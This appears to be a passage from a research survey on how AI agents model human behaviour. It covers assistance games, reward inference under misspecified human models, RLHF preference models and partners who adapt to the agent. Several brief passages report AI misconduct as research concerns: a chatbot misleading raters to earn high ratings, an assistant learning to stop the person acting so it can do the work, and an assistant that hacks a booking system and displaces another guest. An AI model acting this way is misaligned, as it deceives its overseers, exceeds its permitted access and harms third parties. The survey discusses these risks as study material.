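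Markkula and Dogar ran no experiments, but the 2019 merge study fits their argument. In that study, whether the robot found the right plan depended on one assumption, that drivers keep away from other cars. But with Markkula and Dogar's method, researchers can remove a feature only if the model already has it, so they may need a detailed model before they can find out which details matter.

The agent in *Moving Out* predicts its partner's action, simulates the results of four possible actions of its own and picks the best. It chose correctly 62.5% of the time with these predictions, but only 25% of the time, no better than chance, when the researchers replaced them with random actions.

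| What the agent used | Completion rate, first test | Completion rate, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Random partner actions | 0.397 | 0.365 |
| Learned predictions | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| A perfect simulator | 0.542 | 0.533 |

In the first test, the learned predictor already provided most of the possible benefit. In the second, a better simulation would have added more benefit than the predictor had.

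In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) found that predicting a partner's actions can do harm. Language models controlled a robot and a simulated human that shared household tasks. When each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and available information. By contrast, letting the agents see what their partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four language models.

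The predictions were often poor. Even with full knowledge of the house, the two Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. The prompts that asked for predictions also described the partner's tools, which may have caused part of the effect. The studies' results may also differ because the agent in *Moving Out* calculated the consequences of its predictions, while the language models only had the predictions as text in their prompts.

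### Helping someone without knowing their goal

The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of human models for training an assistant. It uses an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start.

Formally, an assistance game is a Markov game with an extra variable θ, which describes the goal. Each round begins by drawing θ from a known distribution. The human policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy π_R(a_R | h) can depend only on h, the history of states and actions so far. Both players try to maximise

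```
J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t , a_R,t ; θ) ]
              (sum over all time steps t)
```

where E is the expected value and γ discounts later rewards. The person's actions give the assistant evidence about θ, so it has a reason to pay attention to them. If the human policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem with a hidden variable, and the person is once again part of the environment.

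Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. A chatbot can earn a high rating by misleading the rater. In an assistance game, reward depends on the true goal, so fooling the person earns nothing. This works in training because the true goal is available in the simulator.

In the Minecraft task, a person and an assistant build a house inside a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. Each turn, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from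 it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the assistant can give some help without knowing much about the goal. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has outlined it, but it needs to know the details of the plan to add decorations.

### Learning to predict and learning to act

The researchers first trained several assistants with the same cloned human model and tested them on 1,000 new houses. The model-free assistants used PPO, which also did poorly in the merge study. Each PPO row in the table adds one change to the row above. "Human actions" counts the blocks the human model placed or broke.

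| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training on correct block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO had to learn what the person wanted and how to act on it from one very noisy reward, which also depended on the person's actions. Even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost points. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

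Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions made the signal less noisy, but the assistant and the person no longer shared a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero learns prediction and action separately. A neural network with memory produces four outputs: the assistant's policy, the expected future reward, the likely block type at each position in the finished house, and the human's next action. A search program then tries out possible futures by picking an assistant action, drawing a human action from the predictions, working out the resulting state, and estimating the reward by averaging over the possible goals. The network learns to imitate the search's choices.

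Once trained, the network built 27.3% of the house without the search, just as well as with it, so planning with predictions mattered during training but not afterward. Adding a goal-prediction task to PPO did not produce the best PPO assistant, so predicting the goal was not enough by itself. AssistanceZero also had an advantage unrelated to human models, because its search used the rules of the game, while PPO had to learn their effects by trial and error.

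### Eight human models compared

The researchers then varied the human model. They had recorded 18 sessions with five people, and in half of them an expert player acted as assistant. They trained one clone on the sessions without help, one on the sessions with help and one on both, then turned each into a piKL model. The other two models, PPO and AlphaZero, learned to maximise reward without human data.

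The table gives prediction loss on sessions with an assistant, and how much of a house each model built alone in five minutes.

| Human model | Prediction loss | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 96% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 97% |
| Clone, sessions without help | 2.15 | 13% |
| Clone, sessions with help | 2.06 | 18% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.99 | 17% |
| piKL, sessions without help | 2.37 | 40% |
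| piKL, sessions with help | 2.29 | 42% |
| piKL, all sessions | 2.20 | 44% |
| People | – | 42% |

All eight models fit the pattern from the previous section. The reward-based models built too fast, the clones built too slowly, and the piKL models came close to the human pace. A uniform guess over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people worse than random guessing.

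The match in pace was partly deliberate, because the researchers chose the setting that best balanced accurate prediction with a human pace. Following the clone more closely lowered the loss of the best piKL model to 2.08, but the model then completed only 36% of a house in five minutes.

Next, they trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, judged by how much of the house was finished and how many actions the human needed. Those trained with the reward-based models did worst. The models with the lowest prediction loss did not produce the best assistants, and neither did the most skilled builders. However, every partner in this comparison was simulated, and three of the eight were piKL models.

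The piKL models were also quite simple in that they planned ahead as if the assistant would do nothing. They could respond only to blocks the assistant had already placed.

Eighteen sessions is very little data for a neural network. The researchers added variety by randomly swapping block types, so that a wooden wall in one session could become a stone wall in training. Without this, the prediction loss of the best clone rose from 1.99 to 2.36. But swapping blocks doesn't add examples of how other people would build, and four of the five people in the data had played Minecraft before.

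### The assistant meets real players

Sixteen people then tested an assistant trained with the piKL model based on all sessions. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human who could not see the plan. The order varied, and participants were not told which assistant they had.

Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < .05). They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For instance, if a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others.

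The imitation-trained assistant first used 10,000 simulated sessions to learn to predict a cloned builder, then learned to copy the expert's play in the recorded sessions. Since the expert helped in only nine sessions, more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The study also tested an assistant based on only one of the eight human models, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed a difference between piKL and a plain clone.

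### Starting from a competent player

When recordings of human play are scarce, a human model can first learn the basics of a task from another source. In the method that Yang and colleagues call the optimal behaviour prior, the model starts as a copy of a self-play agent and then learns from human games. Their self-play agent was trained in many *Overcooked* kitchens.

A new neural network normally starts with random weights, so its first predictions resemble random behavior. It then has to learn everything from the recordings, including how to make soup. A network that can already cook only has to learn from them how people fall short of perfect play.

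The researchers tested the method on simulated people in five kitchens that the human models had not seen. The optimal behaviour prior did not improve prediction loss, which was 1.60 for a plain clone and 1.70 with the prior, or 1.61 if human data could change only the network's last layer. But two copies of the plain clone never delivered any soup, while the models with the prior completed deliveries and came much closer to the simulated human's score.

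The reason was that *Overcooked* runs so fast that about half of the recorded human actions were "wait". The plain clone had lowered its loss by assigning too much probability to waiting, and it got stuck before completing a delivery. Calculating the loss separately for waiting and for all other actions revealed the problem.

The difference carried over to the agents trained with these models. Agents trained with the optimal behaviour prior scored highest with the simulated human in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than one trained only with copies of itself, so using a bad human model can be worse than using none.

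The test favoured the method because the simulated human followed a sensible plan and waited on half of its turns. Such a player is bound to be closer to optimal than to random. People who follow a convention that never arises in self-play would be a harder test.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data a driving agent needs if it learns the basics through self-play. Like the Hanabi researchers, they penalized the agent during self-play for straying from a clone, in this case a clone of human drivers. In the tests, the other vehicles followed recorded human paths.

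| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly changed them. An agent trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the agents trained with human data left the road more often than the agent trained without it. Thirty minutes of data made almost no difference to a combined score for reaching the destination safely (0.968 against 0.967). The right amount of data therefore depends on which failures matter most. The recorded vehicles could not react to the agent, so the study doesn't show how much data an agent would need to negotiate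 with other drivers.

### A procedure for choosing the level of detail

These studies suggest a procedure, although some steps have much better support than others.

1. Start with the simplest model that can do the task. Constant speed and constant acceleration did surprisingly well in driving, so they make good baselines. But simple models are not always enough. The reward-based models, which needed no human data, produced the worst Minecraft assistants.

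2. Test the model on people who contributed nothing to its training data. If only five people provide 18 sessions, setting aside a few sessions at random will mostly test the model on people it already knows. The need for this step follows from basic statistics. The *Overcooked* planners also show the danger of skipping it, since they often earned little or nothing with a clone other than the one they had planned for.

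3. Add detail where errors change the agent's decisions. Designers can go through recorded encounters, replace the model's prediction with what the person did and check whether the agent would have acted differently. The merge study and the clones that waited too much both show that one specific error can ruin an agent's performance. But none of these studies compared targeted improvements with the same effort spent on general accuracy.

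4. Test the agent with several human models, including ones it did not train with. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with all eight of theirs. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise gives its assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in the tests. Jiang and colleagues' results support this step too, because realism scores did not reliably identify the best training partner. However, all the simulated people may share the same flaw.

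5. Stop adding detail when results with people no longer improve. This step has the least direct evidence, because few studies have compared several human models by testing the resulting agents with people. In the *Overcooked* study by Liang and colleagues, the most elaborate method clearly beat a plain clone in one kitchen but not in the other, so the stopping point probably differs between tasks. Small studies can also miss real improvements. With 16 participants, the AssistanceZero rating had a margin of error of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In traffic, average results may level off while the model still lacks the rare late reactions that cause crashes, so designers have to test for those separately.

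## How wrong can a human model be before the agent misreads what people want?

A driving agent can get by with a wrong human model if its plans still turn out well, as they often did in the merge study. An assistant usually needs more than a forecast, because it has to work out what people want before it can help them get it. To do this, it runs its human model in reverse and looks for the goals that would make the observed actions likely:

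```
P(θ | actions)  ∝  P(actions | θ, human model) × P(θ)
```

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the person's reward, and P(θ) is the prior, the agent's belief about θ before it observes the person. Estimating θ from the person's behavior is called reward inference. The formula includes the human model, so an error about how people choose becomes an error in the agent's estimate of their goals.

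### A short-sighted walker

Chan and colleagues simulated a walker on a frozen lake of 5 × 5 squares, with holes in the ice and two squares that give a reward. A walker who plans at most four steps ahead notices only the nearer reward and heads for it, however much the farther one is worth. An agent that assumes the walker is noisily rational will conclude that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the farther one.

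A simplified version with invented numbers shows how large the mistake is. Suppose each reward is worth 1 or 4 points and the agent considers all four combinations equally likely. The agent assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, then sees them go to the nearer reward.

| Near and far reward | Belief before | Predicted chance of going near | Belief after one walk | Belief after two walks |
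|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 and 4 | 25% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 and 1 | 25% | 95% | 48% | 64% |
| 4 and 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 18% |

If the rewards are really 1 and 4, the agent's belief in the truth falls from 25% to 2% after one walk and to 0.2% after a second. An agent that knew about the walker's short sight would stay at 25%. It would learn nothing from these walks, because the walker would go to the nearer reward in all four cases. In their full simulations, Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the agent worse off than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its prior.

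### Biases that make people easier to read

The same study found that a person's bias can help the agent infer what they want, if the agent knows about the bias. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 points and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker goes around the hole to the far reward in both cases, so the agent can't learn the near reward's value from the route. But a walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth anything, so an agent that knows about this limit can tell from the route whether the near reward has value.

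Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The agent knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to work out which of four rewards the driver was pursuing.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the agent did no better than guessing among the four. These drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward, while short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

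Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational commuter always takes the better of two routes, whether it is better by 1 point or by 5. A Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the better route more often when the difference is larger, so an observer can infer how strongly the commuter prefers it from how often they take it.

In 20 randomly generated environments, every bias tested except a distorted view of gains and losses made inference better, at some strength, than it was with a rational person. However, the best strength for each bias was chosen after the results were known, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. The improvements also all depend on a correct human model.

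An approximately correct model of a person's bias often gave part of the benefit of an exact one. In many cases, an agent that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as when the agent assumed a steep discount on later rewards but the person really planned only a fixed number of steps ahead.

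### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

The agent might try to learn the person's goals and biases together instead of assuming a bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

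Someone who walks around a hole in the ice to get home may be rational, with a reward R that gives 4 points for getting home and −10 for falling in. Or they may be anti-rational, with the opposite reward −R, and always choose the worst option available.

| Action | Value to a rational person with reward R | Value to an anti-rational person with reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around the hole | 4 (best, so chosen) | −4 (worst, so chosen) |
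| Walk into the hole | −10 | 10 |

The two people act alike in every situation, so we cannot tell them apart with any experiment on their behaviour. But an assistant that accepts the second explanation will try to get people into holes.

This is one case of a more general result. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. So every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, even if the agent knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, there is a compatible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could possibly lose.

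When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring the shortest doesn't help. The program for the anti-rational person is only two minus signs longer than the one for the rational person. Some absurd explanations are also very short, such as that the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do.

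### Where the missing assumptions could come from

The modest assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them is enough to rule out the anti-rational person. In the Boltzmann formula, this means requiring β to be positive. Without that requirement, reversing the signs of both β and the action values would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, because the formula depends on their product. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution and hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as a mistake and cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

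Simplicity may not fail as badly as they argue. They show that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be complicated, but they also need it to be more complicated than the absurd alternatives, which they present as a conjecture. If the brain contains something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for human behaviour might contain them too. A similar argument would seem to count against physics, where a bare list of all events is one of many theories that reproduce the data.

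Physicists can test a theory by its predictions, but all these explanations of a person predict the same behaviour. The assistant needs to separate the person's goals from their mistakes, because it is supposed to serve the goals and make up for the mistakes. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the problem of the minus signs remains, because R is at most a few symbols simpler than −R, and more data does not widen the gap.

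People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which an agent could perhaps learn from them. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

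Another possible source is the process that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether it uses her cards or Bob's confidence, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure stood for, which is hard to work out for a brain.

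Learning people's biases from data has had little success so far. Chan and colleagues note that Rohin Shah and others tried it in 2019 and gained very little over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah's team blamed their neural network planner, which was less reliable than exact calculation.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Designers have to assume some model of how people act, and it will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether an approximately correct human model leads to an approximately correct inferred reward. Their agent picked the reward parameters θ under which its human model gave the recorded actions the highest probability. They measured the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward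 by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

They begin with a negative result. Take any task with continuous actions, such as steering, along with any assumed human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small. There is always a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and for every goal, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong:

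```
‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²  >  ½ × (largest possible squared distance between two rewards)
```

In their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1. People whose θ is near 1 prefer high settings, and people whose θ is near 0 prefer low ones. The agent sees one action, a setting of 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and they also have an unusual liking for settings extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour, so the assumed model is almost perfect, but the agent still gets θ wrong because the quirk explains the only action it saw.

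Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data. They then prove a positive result under two conditions. Exactly one θ must fit the data best under the person's true policy, and both the true and the assumed policy must be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then:

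```
average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²  ≤  (2/c) × average of KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)
```

The average on the left is over possible data sets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters. Reducing the human model's divergence lowers the limit on the reward error in direct proportion. But the reward error is a squared distance, so halving the limit on the distance itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The guarantee is also weak when c is small, which happens when people's actions depend little on their goals.

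Log-concavity rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But ordinary tasks can break the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For two biases, the divergence itself is also limited. It grows at most in proportion to the model's error about the person's discount factor, or about their beliefs on how the world works. These limits can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 for the person and 0.98 in the model, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500, while a model that guessed at random among the five actions would never exceed about 1.6.

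The experiments were more encouraging than these limits, because a small divergence came with a small reward error in every test. Some tests used three small gridworlds, where simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. Others used the video game *Lunar Lander*, where the agent had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play.

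Ten people also played *Lunar Lander*. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the players' combined play and used it as the true human policy. They then shifted the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the clone, and the reward error fell. This is limited evidence about human models in practice, because each step was certain to bring the assumed model closer to the true policy, and a designer who adds a plausible bias can't be sure of that.

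### Which errors can reward inference tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to comparing rewards by the distance between lists of numbers. For a reward R, 0.001R and −0.001R are very close but rank all policies in opposite order. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A human model is ε-robust to a type of person if the reward the agent infers is guaranteed to be within ε of that person's true reward on this measure.

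The Boltzmann model is ε-robust to people if and only if they act exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward no more than ε away from their true one. A wrong value of β meets this condition, however wrong it is, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown. Changing β has the same effect as multiplying all rewards by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

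Other small errors can make the agent badly misread what people want. If people's policies may differ even slightly from the model in an arbitrary way, there is no guarantee about the preferences the agent infers using the Boltzmann model, or any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Suppose two routes differ by 0.02 points. With β = 1, a commuter takes the better one 50.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point in behaviour reverses the inferred preference. This mistake matters little if the commuter hardly cares which route they take, but the agent can't be sure of that, because the same 50.5% would also fit a very erratic commuter with a lot at stake.

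A wrong discount factor also removes any useful guarantee, however small the error. For example, a reward might give someone 90 points for entering a room and take away 100 when they leave one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the visit is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so it has no effect on behaviour. At 0.95, it is worth −5. If the person's true factor is 0.9 and the agent assumes 0.95, the agent can't tell from behaviour whether the person's reward includes these points, even though its own calculations depend on them. Making both numbers a thousand times larger would still not change the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for slightly wrong assumptions about how actions change the world.

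These results seem to contradict the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues, which covers errors in the discount factor. The results differ mainly because of what the agent already knows. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the agent had to infer only one number, such as the position of a landing pad, which left no room for hidden patterns. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require a worst-case guarantee. They also point out that there is usually no single best-fitting reward, although the theorem requires one, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

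Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the bad cases by restricting the rewards the agent considers, as long as the true reward is among them. This makes reward inference more reliable for a narrow task, where designers know nearly everything about the goal, than for a general assistant. Neither paper estimates how often large errors would occur with real people.

### Options the person never considered

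The agent can also be wrong about what people were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But because the shopper noticed only one pack, the robot can't tell from the purchase which they would prefer.

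Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this mistake in four gridworlds, where a simulated person demonstrated a route past lava. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Robot's mistake about the options | Was the best option really open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
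| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person's choice was the worst of all the options the robot believed the person had. For example, a person who can choose only between two long routes through lava takes the slightly better one. If the robot believes that shorter routes with less lava were available, it infers that the person likes lava and long walks.

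The researchers suggest assuming that people have many options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. But the robot in the peanut example assumed many options and still drew the wrong conclusion. An agent that makes this assumption may still infer a preference about something the person never noticed.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Companies that train chatbots on human ratings also infer rewards from choices. Typically, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The standard human model for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

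```
P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))
```

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well. Several papers from 2026 examine what happens when it doesn't hold.

People's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. Measured by average log-odds, the raters favour a and b over c and d. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are lower on average for a and b, so the fitted reward reverses the raters' overall preference, although the numbers were chosen to produce this result.

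Raters also disagree with each other. Suppose half of them choose the shorter answer 90% of the time and the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. In the pooled data, each answer wins half the comparisons, as if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal such groups, and that detecting them requires raters to rank at least three answers at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the pooled score depends on which raters and answers the company samples and how it combines the results, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

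*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines how many comparisons are needed to learn from raters who deviate from the Bradley–Terry model. If the model holds exactly, doubling the number of answers slightly more than doubles the comparisons needed. With any deviation, each doubling eventually quadruples them. The paper stresses that this does not make training on ratings useless. The result covers only how many comparisons are needed, so it doesn't show how wrong the inferred reward would be.

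Training can then magnify an error in the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the learned reward into a part that reflects what users accept and a part that reflects some irrelevant feature. Optimising the sum favours answers with a lot of that feature. In one small example, training lowers the share of answers that users would accept, even though the reward accurately predicted users' choices before training. A statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes when it is safe to optimise a learned reward as one of the field's most important open problems.

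One proposed remedy is for the agent to stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single best guess. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) expects this to help with some errors. If raters like answers with a few emojis, for instance, an uncertain agent can recognise that it has no evidence about answers full of them. But uncertainty does not correct feedback that is systematically wrong. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees only that the booking succeeded and gives a thumbs up. Unless its human model accounts for what users can't see, the agent will count each such rating as evidence that they approve of the hacking.

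## What if people change in response to the agent?

Most of the human models discussed so far follow a fixed policy. The policy may be noisy, biased or wrong, but it stays the same while the agent learns. Real people learn the agent's habits, form beliefs about what it is trying to do and adjust their strategy. For example, someone who finds that a delivery robot always stops for them will soon stop making room for it.

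Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe a changing partner by a rule f that turns everything the partner has observed so far, h_t, into the partner's current policy:

```
fixed person:     π_H(a_H | s)
changing person:  π_H,t(a_H | s),   where π_H,t = f(h_t)
```

The agent's transition function averages over the human policy, so it now changes with time t as well. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

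A person who only reacts to the agent doesn't cause this problem. For example, a player who always copies the other side's last move follows a fixed rule, so the agent can treat them as part of the environment as long as the state includes that move. In principle, the agent could treat any learner this way if the state included the learner's whole history. But that history grows with every step, so the agent would never meet the same state twice.

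### Why standard methods lose their guarantees

Q-learning, a classic model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action. After every step it moves the estimate towards what just happened:

```
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]
                              (maximum over all actions b)
```

Here α is the learning rate, which usually shrinks over time. Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, α shrinks in a suitable way, and the environment is stationary. A partner who learns makes the environment non-stationary, so the proof no longer applies, though the method may still work.

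At the doorway from the first section, people gave way 90% of the time when the robot edged forward, so going was worth 8 points on average, compared with 4 for waiting. Suppose people discover that a bump from the robot does no harm, and only 50% still give way. Going is now worth 0. Suppose also that the robot averages the results of all its attempts, as Q-learning does in a one-step task with α = 1/n on the nth attempt. If it had gone 100 times before the change, it will need another 100 attempts before its estimate for going falls to 4, the value of waiting. Each of those attempts earns 4 points less on average than waiting would.

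### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with such changes. The groups are ordered from simple to sophisticated, not by how well the algorithms perform.

Some algorithms ignore the possibility that people change in response to the agent. In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its partner has taken each action, treats these frequencies as a fixed policy and plays the best response. This works well when the partner's policy is fixed, but an agent that has learned to respond to one strategy will keep doing so long after the partner switches to another.

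Others forget old data. If the doorway robot counted only its last 20 attempts, it would notice the change after about 10. But forgetting too much makes it overreact to chance. If it counted only the last five, it would conclude about 8% of the time that fewer than 70% of people give way, even if nothing had changed. An algorithm called WoLF-PHC (WoLF stands for "win or learn fast") adjusts how fast it learns instead. It changes its policy in small steps when the policy is doing better than its past average, and in larger steps when it is doing worse. Its designers aimed for it to settle down when both players use it, but it may not do so with any other partner, including a person.

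Forgetting also can't help an agent that has stopped collecting the relevant data. Once the robot goes back to waiting, it will not notice if people become polite again. One algorithm in the survey, R-max#, deals with this by occasionally retrying actions it has not taken lately.

An agent can also prepare for a known class of partner. In a hidden-mode Markov decision process, the environment switches at random between a few modes, each with its own fixed transition function, and the agent has to infer the current mode. The robot might model people as having a polite mode, in which they give way 90% of the time, and a bold mode, in which they do so 50% of the time. If it initially gives the bold mode a 10% chance, two refusals in a row raise this to 74%, and the robot waits. It reacts quickly because it already knows both modes. But the designer has to fix the number of modes in advance,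 and people may develop a habit that matches none of them.

An agent can build its own list of partner models as it learns. The RL-CD algorithm (reinforcement learning with context detection) keeps several models of the environment and uses whichever currently predicts best. When all of them predict badly, it starts a new one. If people return to an old habit, the agent can reuse the old model. This method works only if people stay the same long enough to be modeled, so it fails with someone who changes a little every day.

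The remaining response is to reason about the partner's reasoning. The robot would try to explain why people stopped giving way. If they stopped because they expect the robot to back down, behaving differently might change that expectation. However, the survey classifies the best-known methods of this type as designed for partners who do not adapt. These methods describe how a person reasons about others, but not how that reasoning changes with experience.

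### Nested reasoning, step by step

An example from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) helps show how the nesting works. A person and an AI agent have to put out a fire, which takes both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher. They can't talk, each can fetch one tool, and the hydrant is closer.

In a level-k model, every player has a level. A level-0 player does not think about the partner, and here takes the nearest tool. A player at any higher level assumes the partner is exactly one level lower and plays the best response.

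| Level | Expects the partner to take | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Hydrant |
| 1 | Hydrant | Extinguisher |
| 2 | Extinguisher | Hydrant |
| 3 | Hydrant | Extinguisher |

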